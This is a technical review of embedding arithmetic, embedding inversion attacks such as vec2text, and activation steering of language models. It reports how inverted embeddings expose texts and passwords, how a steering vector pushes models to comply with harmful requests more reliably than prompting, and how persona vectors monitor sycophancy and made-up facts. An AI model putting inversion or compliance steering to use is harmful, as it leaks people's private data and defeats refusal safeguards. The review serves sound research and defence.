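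The embedding method subtracts one image vector from another and looks for text that fits the result. Xu and colleagues compared it with a vision-language model they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They report that their model improved on other methods by more than 50% and did far better than embedding arithmetic on both tasks.

They suggest two reasons why the arithmetic fails. An image contains many details that have nothing to do with the relation, such as the background, and these remain after subtraction. Training also brings the image and text vectors of each item close together, but this doesn't make the differences between items match between text and images. Suppose "egg" is (10, 0, 0) both as text and as an image, while "chicken" is (10, 1, 0) as text and (10, 0, 1) as an image. The two vectors for "chicken" have a cosine of 0.99, but the difference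 between "egg" and "chicken" in text is at right angles to the difference in images.

The choice of relations also puts the arithmetic at a disadvantage. The test includes opposites, which no constant offset can represent, and parts and wholes, for which Kiho Park and colleagues found no common direction even for words. The reasoning model had also been trained on 300 questions for each task, while the arithmetic used the embeddings as they were. We therefore can't infer from the model's lead how well image arithmetic would do on relations that work for words, such as countries and their capitals.

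## Editing a text by changing its embedding

A search with an edited vector only has to find the closest document in a collection. Editing a text is harder, because the result has to be a new text. The procedure has three steps:

1. Embed the text, which gives a vector e.
2. Add a concept vector v, multiplied by a strength α. If the model's embeddings all have length 1, rescale e + αv to length 1 as well.
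3. Decode the result by finding a text whose embedding is as close to it as possible.

The third step is the hard one, because an embedding model turns text into numbers but can't turn numbers back into text. We can't try every text either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^144 different texts of 32 tokens.

Embedding inversion means recovering a text from its embedding. If a guess has a cosine of 1 with the target, it is almost certainly the original text. An edited vector usually isn't the embedding of any text, because the space is continuous and there are only finitely many texts of a given length. If our best guess for an edited vector has a cosine of 0.9, we can't tell whether a better text exists.

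Most research on decoding concerns inversion, partly because companies store embeddings in databases as if they were safer than the texts themselves.

### Guessing and correcting

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, the starting point for most later methods. Vec2text uses two models of about 235 million parameters each. The first is trained on pairs of texts and embeddings to generate a text from a given embedding. The texts it generates tend to be on the right topic but get details wrong.

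vec2text then embeds the guess and gives the second model the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. The difference is an offset from what the guess means to what it should mean. The second model writes a corrected text, and vec2text embeds that for the next round. The method therefore has to query the embedding model repeatedly, but it doesn't need to know the model's weights.

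In one example, the target was the embedding of a sentence about a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave the date as 11 August 1974 and the town as Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second had the right year but still the wrong day and town (0.99). The third lacked only a comma (0.99), and the fourth matched the sentence exactly (1.00).

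Beam search improves the results further. It keeps several guesses in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The next table shows how often the recovered text matched the original exactly.

| Embedding model and texts | Length in tokens | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
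| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | about 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | about 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The often-quoted figure of 92% therefore comes from the most thorough search, on short texts like those used in training. In a separate comparison, a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them was right 4.2% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the version that embedded them. The first guess made little difference, since 20 rounds recovered 50.0% of the texts when Morris and colleagues started from random tokens and 51.6% when they started as usual.

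For the 81-token passages, the embeddings of the recovered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target embeddings, but only 8.0% of the texts matched the originals exactly. A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that names and numbers are right. This is a bigger problem for editing, where there is no original to compare the result with.

### Why recovery rates differ so much

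In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with the published models. They recovered 94.0% of the Wikipedia texts and 8.1% of the 81-token passages, close to the original results. For the 32-token OpenAI embeddings, the original decoder was not public, so they used the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and exact recovery fell from 60.9% to 4.8%. The embeddings came from the same OpenAI model both times, so the recovery rate depends on the decoder as well as the embedding.

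The 128-token model also recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of hard ones. Text embeddings therefore keep some information about spelling, even for strings with little meaning.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and retrained it for GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long.

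| Type of text | GTR-base | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Both studies tested GTR-base on Wikipedia text, but the recovery rate was 92.0% in one and 9.0% in Elaasar and Lopes's. Most of the gap must come from the attack and the choice of texts. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and used no beam search. They also ignored capitalization, which raised their figures slightly. They trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, while the decoder that reached 92.0% was trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages like those in its test. The 9.0% is what a quick attack recovers from unprotected vectors, and a longer search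 might recover much more.

The texts in the newer study are all about the same length, so it can't show how recovery changes with length. Its ranking of the three models is tentative because it is based on one training run per model. The high rates for health questions may partly reflect repeated phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder could produce with little information from the vector.

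### Translating between embedding spaces

vec2text needs newly trained models for every embedding model. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, instead trained one decoder for embeddings from their own model, FLAN-T5, and translated other models' vectors into its space. The translation is a single matrix W, estimated from texts for which the attacker has both embeddings. If each row of E₁ is a text's embedding in the other model and the same row of E₂ is its embedding in FLAN-T5, then

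W = (E₁ᵀE₁)⁻¹E₁ᵀE₂

This is the W that minimizes the squared distance between E₁W and E₂. Suppose the first model gives two texts the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second gives them (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rows of W are then the second pair of vectors. If a third text has the vector (0.8, 0.6) in the first model, W predicts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0, 1) in the second. The closer the text's actual vector in the second model is to (0, 1), the better a linear map connects the two spaces.

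When W was estimated from 1,000 texts, the translated vectors had average cosines of 0.89 to 0.95 with the real FLAN-T5 embeddings for six models, including two from OpenAI. Random vectors scored about zero, but they are a weak baseline when embeddings crowd together. If W is estimated from a single text, every translated vector is a multiple of that text's FLAN-T5 embedding, so the vectors' directions don't distinguish other texts from each other. Yet Chen and colleagues report cosines consistently above 0.8. If that includes the runs with one text, most of the cosine comes from crowding.

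The decoded texts are better evidence. Rouge-L measures how much of the original's word sequence a reconstruction keeps, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 7 for random vectors, about 10 with one known text, and between 38 and 46 with 1,000. FLAN-T5's own embeddings scored 54, so the decoder loses more of the text than the translation does. The claim that one leaked text is enough for a partly successful attack looks too strong, since 10 is barely above the 7 for random vectors.

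*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for leaked texts. As *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the method, a language model proposes candidate sentences, and a linear map predicts their embeddings in the target model from those in the attacker's own model. During the search, the attacker queries the target model and uses the embeddings it returns to update the map by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a decoder that needs no repeated queries. The decoder starts from a text of blanks and fills them in over several passes, guided only by the vector.

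The success of linear maps suggests that different embedding models arrange meanings in partly similar ways. This may be because they learn from similar text, where the same words occur together. A linear map preserves sums and differences, so any exact analogy in one space remains exact after translation. But it may stretch some directions more than others, which changes angles and nearest neighbours, so two spaces can share linear structure without having identical geometry. A direct test for editing would be to find a concept vector in one model, translate it with W and check whether it makes the same change in the other.

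### A language model that reads embeddings

vec2text and ALGEN aim to recover texts that exist. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, built a decoder for vectors that belong to no text. It is an embedding language model, a type that Guy Tennenholtz and colleagues had introduced in 2024 for film reviews. The prompt of such a model can contain an embedding in place of a word.

ctELM combines Llama-3.1-8B with BGE-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. A small network, the adapter, converts these to the 4,096 numbers of a Llama token. Llama then treats the result like any other token, so a user can ask for the text of the abstract and insert the vector where the abstract would be.

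Ondov and colleagues trained the adapter and a small set of added weights in Llama on about 190,000 abstracts of clinical trials, using five tasks:

- write out the abstract from its embedding
- write one section, such as the results
- summarise the abstract in plain language
- list five things that two abstracts have in common
- list five differences between two abstracts

GPT-4o mini wrote the reference answers for the last three tasks. With the same total number of examples, training on all five tasks did not produce measurably worse reconstructions than training on the first task alone.

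The main measure is semantic consistency, the cosine between the embedding of the generated text and the target vector. On abstracts not used in training, ctELM scored 0.86. The published vec2text model scored 0.70, and a version trained further on such abstracts scored 0.77. Embedding each section separately raised vec2text's score to 0.82, but this gives the decoder several vectors per abstract. The abstracts average 304 tokens, while vec2text was built for 128, and vec2text also used a much smaller language model than ctELM.

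ctELM did less well on a stricter test, in which a language model judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the decoded abstract described the same trial as the original. ctELM averaged only 0.34, and vec2text scored 0.26. Typical errors were replacing the antibiotic telithromycin with clarithromycin, changing 463 patients to 1,000, and leaving out one of three treatment groups. ctELM's fluency score was 0.92, against 0.29 for vec2text, so its mistakes are easy to overlook.

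These errors occurred before anyone had edited a vector. Similarly, search rankings changed when researchers rebuilt an embedding from sparse autoencoder features, before they switched any feature off. To measure what an edit does, we have to compare the text decoded from the edited vector with both the original text and the text decoded from the unedited vector.

To check whether ctELM can decode new points, Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of random pairs of abstracts. One pair described a trial of group therapy for depressed teenagers and a trial about high blood pressure, and ctELM decoded their average as a trial of behavioural therapy for patients with high blood pressure. Two medically trained experts, both co-authors of the paper, then saw 50 pairs of abstracts, one real and one generated, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the generated abstract 44% of the time,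 where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. With vec2text, they chose the generated abstract only once in 50 pairs, although vec2text had the easier task of decoding the embeddings of real abstracts.

Semantic consistency is less informative for such averages. If two embeddings of length 1 have cosine c, their average has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each of them. For c = 0.31, the value Parupudi measured for random texts with BGE-large, this is 0.81. A decoder that returned one of the two abstracts would therefore score about 0.81, close to ctELM's 0.82.

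### Changing the patients in a trial

Ondov and colleagues looked for concept vectors for patients' sex and age. For sex, they collected 25 trials with only men and 25 with only women, leaving out trials of conditions that affect only one sex, such as prostate cancer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each abstract with the sex reversed, which gave 50 pairs that should differ only in sex. They trained a linear classifier to separate the male abstracts from the female ones and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector. For age, they did the same with children and older adults.

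The rewrites keep other differences out of the vector. If the trials with men had more often been about heart disease, the classifier could have used the disease instead of the sex. With pairs, every disease appears equally often in both groups, and so does GPT-4o's writing style. A plane can almost always separate 100 points in 1,024 dimensions, whatever their labels, so separating the groups is not by itself evidence that the classifier used the sex. The average difference between the paired embeddings would be a natural alternative, especially since, for truthfulness, the average difference steered language models much better than the best probe did.

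We can judge the edits by whether they changed the intended attribute, preserved everything else and left the text fluent.

The edits clearly changed the intended attribute. GPT-4o read the patients' sex or age from the generated abstracts, and the change was complete at a strength of about 1 or −1. Smaller strengths did not always give an intermediate result. For sex, they produced some abstracts about both sexes or neither, but others about all-male or all-female trials. For age, some patients were between the two groups and others were still at the extremes.

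The evidence that the edit leaves everything else in the text unchanged is weak. Besides reading off the sex or age, the only check was semantic consistency, which stayed fairly high but dropped somewhat when the change was complete. For edited vectors, this score compares the new text with the edited vector, not with the original abstract. If the concept vector also changed the disease, a text with the wrong disease could still score well.

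A model can also score well by returning the original abstract unchanged. Suppose the original embedding and the concept vector both have length 1 and are at right angles. After an edit of strength α, the original and edited embeddings have a cosine of 1/√(1 + α²), which is 0.89 for α = 0.5 and 0.71 for α = 1. At α = 0.5, the unchanged abstract would then score higher than ctELM does on unedited embeddings.

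A better check would compare the disease, treatment and study design before and after the edit. The language model used to judge consistency already checked these for unedited vectors. But some changes would be correct, because a trial in children may need a different dose. An edit should preserve whatever doesn't depend on the attribute, and deciding what that includes takes medical knowledge.

GPT-4o also tried to tell generated abstracts from real ones. It mistook the generated abstract for the real one in 39% of cases without an edit, 38% after an edit for sex and 40% after an edit for age, so these edits didn't make the abstracts less plausible. But the test used a strength of 0.5, at which many abstracts had not fully changed. These results don't show how far a vector can move before the text stops making sense, or whether a complete change is as plausible as a partial one.

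### Asking a model to rewrite the text

Anyone who has the original text can simply ask a language model to change it. Ondov and colleagues did this to get data for the two concept vectors, using GPT-4o to reverse the sex or age in 100 abstracts. They checked the intended change and the other details of the study by hand in every rewrite.

A model that rewrites the text directly can copy every drug name and patient count that should stay the same. ctELM has to reconstruct them from a single vector, and it often fails even without an edit. A fair comparison would give both methods the same abstracts and score them on the same three measures. Direct rewriting would probably score much higher on preservation, and ctELM seems unlikely to make up the difference elsewhere if the goal is an accurate edited text.

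Editing the embedding makes more sense when the original text is missing or the goal is to explore the embedding space. Tennenholtz and colleagues reported that embedding language models matched the average of two embeddings more closely than a language model asked to combine the two texts. This is an advantage only if we want the average, and a person might well prefer the combined text.

Decoding can also show what a concept vector contains. If moving an embedding along the age vector also changes surgery to counselling in the decoded text, the vector includes more than age. This side effect would be a flaw in an editing tool, but it is useful to know about before using the vector to filter a search. Steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states while it generates text, has the same kind of side effect.

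## Steering a model's answers by adding vectors

Text editing through embeddings fails mostly at the decoding step. Steering needs no separate decoding step, because the language model turns its changed hidden states into words as usual. The model still has access to the whole prompt, so it doesn't have to recover names and numbers from a single vector.

### The difference of means

The standard method has four steps:

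1. Choose a trait, such as a formal tone, and write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for it.
2. Run the prompts through the model and keep one hidden state from each, all at the same layer.
3. Average the hidden states with the trait, average those without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector v.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, replace each hidden state h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength.

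Suppose we use two questions, one about coffee and one about exercise, and the hidden states have two coordinates:

| Question | Formal | Not formal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (5, 2) | (4, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Exercise | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Average | (3, 2.5) | (3, 0.5) | (0, 2) |

The first coordinate depends mostly on the topic, and averaging removes it from the vector. Adding the vector with α = 1.5 changes a new hidden state from (2, 0) to (2, 3).

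Researchers differ in which hidden states they use. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, average the hidden states over all tokens of the answer. They had a stronger model write the questions and instructions, but the model they wanted to steer wrote the answers, because the vector has to come from its own hidden states. A judge model then removed answers that didn't follow the instruction.

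*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists four alternatives to the difference of means: principal component analysis, linear regression, logistic regression and Recursive Feature Machines. Each produces one direction per layer, and the fourth step stays the same.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Kang and colleagues made vectors for three traits in four models: answering in another language, complying with harmful requests, and being concise. They tried four layers and five strengths for each, after scaling every vector to length 1. These are the settings they chose:

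| Model | Language | Compliance | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 6, strength 4 | layer 14, strength 6 | layer 14, strength 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | layer 16, strength 4 | layer 36, strength 8 | layer 36, strength 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | layer 10, strength 40 | layer 22, strength 80 | layer 22, strength 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | layer 12, strength 80 | layer 28, strength 80 | layer 28, strength 80 |

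Steering worked best for language about a fifth of the way through each model, and for the other two traits a little before the middle. At the latest layer tested, language steering failed at every strength, presumably because too few layers remained to act on the change. The sweep was coarse, and better settings may lie outside its range, since language steering did best at the earliest layer tested and several of the chosen strengths were the highest tested (8 for Llama and 80 for Qwen).

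The effect of a given strength depends on the scale of the model's hidden states, which is why the Qwen strengths are about ten times the Llama strengths. Strengths are easier to interpret if we don't scale v to length 1, because a strength of 1 then moves a hidden state by the average difference between hidden states for text with and without the trait.

When the steering strength is too high, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. One likely reason is that transformer blocks rescale a hidden state to a standard length before they use it. If the hidden state is (10, 0) and we add 5 along the second coordinate, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original. If we add 40, the similarity falls to 0.24, and little of what the model had computed about the text remains after rescaling.

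Subbiah and colleagues therefore required a minimum level of coherence when choosing each vector's layer and strength. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they kept the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. They tested each setting on only five questions, so some of the chosen settings may have scored best by luck.

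Even with tuning, many of the 36 style traits tested were hard to steer in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and a formal or informal tone worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and the style of a tweet worked badly in both. The method adds the same vector at every token, which suits a tone that runs through the whole text better than it suits rhyme, which matters only at the ends of lines.

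Subbiah and colleagues made the vectors from short questions, and many traits became much weaker when the models wrote summaries or emails instead. Different judges scored the two kinds of task on different scales, which may explain part of the drop.

### Recursive Feature Machines and 512 concepts

The largest test of steering so far is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) first released as a preprint and the journal *Science* published in February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* illustrates with examples:

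- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist or a social influencer
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- preferences for places, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson

For each concept, the researchers used about 100 prompts related to it and 100 that were not. They learned the vectors with Recursive Feature Machines instead of averaging. An earlier version of the paper by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), *Aggregate and conquer*, gives the procedure for one layer:

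1. Label the hidden states 1 or 0, and fit a non-linear predictor that scores a new hidden state by its distance from the labelled ones.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient g, which lists how much the prediction changes when each coordinate of the hidden state increases slightly.
3. Multiply every number in g by every number in g to get a matrix, and average these matrices over all prompts. Call the result M.
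4. Fit the predictor again, now measuring the distance between x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.
5. Use the main direction of M (its top eigenvector) as the concept vector.

Suppose two prompts have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their matrices average to [[9, 0], [0, 1]], whose main direction is (1, 0). In the next round, a step of 1 along the first coordinate counts as a distance of 3 and a step of 1 along the second counts as 1, so the predictor is more sensitive to the first coordinate, which affected its output more. A gradient and its negative give the same matrix, so M can't show whether (1, 0) or (−1, 0) adds the concept, and the sign has to be determined from the labels.

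Beaglehole and colleagues repeat this for every layer and add each vector at its own layer, using the same strength throughout. To combine concepts, they add a weighted sum of the concept vectors. In their examples, this made Llama-3.1-8B give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They also report that these vectors steered models toward some concepts when vectors from earlier contrastive methods did not.

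That last result is a little surprising, because a Recursive Feature Machine looks for the direction that best predicts a concept, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best predicted truthfulness was poor for steering. But they tested only linear probes, and a direct comparison would also have to hold the side effects of both methods equal.

The *Science* paper reports that concept vectors transfer across human languages. According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the method works in Chinese and Hindi as well as in English. Beaglehole and colleagues also found, across hundreds of concepts, that newer and larger models were easier to steer. If this holds generally, the weak results of Subbiah and colleagues may not apply to models much larger than the two they tested.

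### Monitoring and training with persona vectors

We can also use a steering vector to measure a trait, by projecting a hidden state onto the vector and reading off the length. In *Persona vectors* (Anthropic, 2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used differences of means in this way for three unwanted traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make up facts. The projection at the last token of a prompt gives warning of a trait before the model starts to answer. The same measurement can show whether further training has shifted a model towards a trait, or which training texts are likely to do so.

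Chen and colleagues also steered models during training. To keep a model from becoming sycophantic when trained on data that would make it so, they added the sycophancy vector to its hidden states during training. Suppose the hidden states start at 1 along this vector, and fitting the data requires a value of 4. Ordinary training changes the model's weights until the hidden states reach 4. If we add 3 along the vector throughout training, the hidden states are already at 4, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. When we stop adding the vector after training, the hidden states return to 1. Chen and colleagues found that this method limited the unwanted shift and did less damage to the model's general abilities than subtracting the vector after training.

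Beaglehole and colleagues compared monitoring through hidden states with asking a model to judge the text. On HaluEval, a set of answers with and without made-up facts, a detector that combined Recursive Feature Machines from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o, which was prompted to judge the answers. But logistic regression on a single layer reached 92.8%, so nearly all the advantage comes from training a detector on labelled examples from the same benchmark, which GPT-4o didn't have.

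Subbiah and colleagues warn that a monitor may become unreliable on texts unlike those used to make the vector. They tested only steering, but a vector that captures features of short answers as well as the trait would cause problems for both steering and monitoring.

### When two vectors overlap

People usually want several things from an answer at once, such as German, a formal tone and no more than three sentences. If each has its own vector, the obvious approach is to add the vectors. Whether this works depends partly on the angles between them.

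Let u and v be steering vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, for example u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87). We tuned each separately and found that a strength of 3 works best. If we add both, the push along u is

(3u + 3v) · u = 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5

The push along v is also 4.5. Each trait is pushed 50% more than we intended, which may be enough to make the text incoherent. If the two traits partly opposed each other, with a cosine of −0.5, each push would be only 1.5.

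One remedy is to make the second vector, v, orthogonal to the first, u. The projection of v onto u is 0.5u, and subtracting it leaves v′ = v − 0.5u = (0, 0.87). Adding 3u + 3v′ gives a push of exactly 3 along u again, but the push along v is 3.75, because 3u still contributes 1.5 and 3v′ contributes 2.25. The result depends on which vector we change. If the cosine were 0.9, the subtraction would remove most of v, leaving v′ with a length of only 0.44.

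A simpler fix is to lower both strengths. With 2u + 2v, the push along each vector is 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the two vectors have cosine c, each needs a strength of 3/(1 + c) to give the same push.

Neither remedy limits the total size of the change. If u and v are at right angles, a push of 3 along each moves the hidden state by √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. Four such vectors move it by 6. A strength that is safe for one vector may therefore be too much for several, even if they don't interfere with each other.

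### Adding language, compliance and conciseness

Kang and colleagues tested addition with the settings from their single-trait sweeps. They added each vector at its own layer, so in Llama-3.1-8B they added the language vector at layer 6 and the compliance vector at layer 14. The angle between the two vectors still matters because the vector added at layer 6 is still part of the sum at layer 14, although the blocks in between may have changed its effect.

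The vectors for the three traits were nearly orthogonal to one another in all four models, except that the language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine similarity in later layers. This similarity was higher for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may reflect length more than a shared meaning.

Kang and colleagues scored each combination using the harmonic mean of its success on each trait and the relevance of the answer. This mean is low if any single score is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25 but an ordinary average of 0.63. Kang and colleagues compared these results with those from asking for the same traits in the prompt.

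| Combination | Steering compared with prompting, on average |
|---|---|
| Language and compliance | Better in all four models |
| Language and conciseness | Generally worse, with more variation between languages |
| All three | Better in all four models, with the most variation |

Kang and colleagues suggest that orthogonal vectors combine well and that the result for conciseness was weaker because the vectors overlapped. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the compliance vector reduced success only for German and Russian, whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity with it in late layers. That fits their explanation, but they call the evidence preliminary.

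Prompting is also a much weaker baseline in some rows than in others. A model trained to refuse harmful requests often still refuses when the prompt tells it not to, so steering beats prompting in both rows that include compliance partly because prompting does badly there. Steering does worse than prompting in the row for short answers in German, which any model can give when asked. Overlap between the vectors does not seem to be the main reason, because the three-way combination contains the same overlapping pair and did not suffer. Comparing each combination with each vector's success on its own would show more directly how much is lost by adding them.

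The relevance score may also miss damage to the model's language. One German answer that Kang and colleagues present as a success contains "Kein Infektion", which should be "Keine Infektion". The test shows that separately tuned vectors can work together, but for harmless traits such as brevity, a prompt is simpler and usually better.

### Adding writing preferences

Subbiah and colleagues found that trait scores were much lower when vectors were combined than when each was used alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, single vectors gave an average trait score of about 76 in Qwen2.5-7B and 72 in Llama-3.1-8B. The next table shows the scores for two vectors used together.

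| Method | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vector made orthogonal to the first | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of the two scaled vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

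The first two methods keep both vectors at or near their full tuned strength, and the text becomes incoherent. This is largely because Subbiah and colleagues had chosen the settings with the strongest trait that still kept the text coherent, so adding a second vector, even one at a right angle, can easily exceed that limit. The first three methods also overlap, because the first and third become identical to the second whenever the two traits have different best layers.

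Averaging unit vectors keeps the text coherent but weakens the traits. The total strength was fixed, so each of two vectors gets half of it, and each of four gets a quarter. With four vectors, most methods produced summaries and emails with no sign of the traits, while the text from the unit-vector methods even became more coherent. At least for those methods, we would expect this from weaker steering, and Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as the number of traits grows.

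Kang and colleagues' better results therefore don't contradict these. Their traits are less related, since the language of an answer has little to do with its length or with whether the model refuses. Two writing styles, such as a children's book and a step-by-step guide, conflict in their word choice. We would need the cosines between the 36 style vectors to know how much of the loss comes from their overlap and how much from moving the hidden state too far.

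### Steering tokens

Instead of adding vectors to hidden states, we can train new input tokens that have the same effect as an instruction. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, did this for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in 50 to 70 words or in capital letters. The method has two stages:

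1. For each behaviour, train the input embedding of one new token. The model sees a question followed by this token and has to predict the same answer as an unchanged copy that sees the question with a written instruction. Only the token's embedding changes.
2. Freeze these tokens and train one more, which stands for "and". The model now sees two behaviour tokens with the "and" token between them, and the copy sees both instructions.

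The "and" token was trained on combinations of 11 behaviours. The other four were held out to test whether the token could also combine behaviours not used in its training. The results for Qwen3-8B are the share of answers that met every requirement.

| Method | Two behaviours, all used in training "and" | Two, at least one new | Three, at least one new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
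| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Tokens joined by the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The trained "and" clearly helps, even for three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. So the model can learn how to combine behaviours separately from the behaviours themselves. But tokens don't always beat written instructions. When at least one of two behaviours was new, Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B did slightly worse with tokens than with instructions, and both models did best with tokens and instructions together.

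The steering vectors in the first row performed too badly to provide much evidence about addition. Their answers scored 1.1 for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning the text was broken. The behaviours are also a poor fit for a vector that stays the same at every token. To stop after 50 to 70 words, for example, a model has to keep track of how much it has written, but the vector pushes towards brevity equally at the first word and the sixtieth.

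Tokens have drawbacks too. Training a token for one behaviour takes up to 50,000 prompts, whereas a difference of means needs a few hundred. The order of the tokens also matters, unlike the order in which vectors are added. With three behaviours, accuracy on the same combination varied by more than 20 percentage points between the best and worst order.

### Conceptors

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as sentiment, which people express in many ways. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) replace the vector with a matrix called a conceptor, which describes a region of the hidden-state space. Herbert Jaeger had developed conceptors for recurrent networks.

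To build one, we collect hidden states from texts about the concept and find the main directions in which they extend. If σ is the average squared length of the hidden states along a direction, the conceptor multiplies that part of any new hidden state by

γ = σ / (σ + 1/a²)

where a is a setting called the aperture. With a = 10, a direction with σ = 0.04 keeps 0.04/0.05 = 80% of its length, while one with a much smaller σ nearly disappears. To steer, we multiply the hidden state by the conceptor C at one layer, and either use the result in its place or mix the two:

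h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

Conceptors can be combined by formulas that resemble logic. NOT A is I − A, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. A AND B is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, and A OR B is NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). If A and B have the same main directions, we can apply the formulas to one direction at a time:

| Share kept by A | Share kept by B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
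| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Adding two vectors pushes along both directions, whereas AND keeps only what two regions share. The same difficulty in distinguishing "and" from "or" arose with sums of query embeddings.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND and AND NOT, but not OR, on the small model Gemma-2-2B. Each of 300 questions had one answer that matched both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. For views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, whose regions overlap by about half, both operations shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but only slightly. AND raised the probability of the answer that matched both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ answer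 from 0.31 to 0.22.

They conclude that AND needs overlapping regions. Yet AND raised the probability of the combined answer by 0.06 for politics and sentiment, which have an overlap of only 0.19, and by 0.05 for the overlapping pair. The model did not choose the combined answer more often for politics and sentiment, which gives their conclusion some support, but two pairs are too few to settle it.

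#### Fewer broken texts

The main practical advantage claimed for conceptors is that they break fewer texts. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as broken if its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal, which catches endless repetition but not short nonsense. By this measure, mixing broke 13% of settings, a difference of means broke 30%, and adding the concept's average hidden state broke 58%. Using Ch in place of h steered more strongly but broke 38% of settings, more than the difference of means did.

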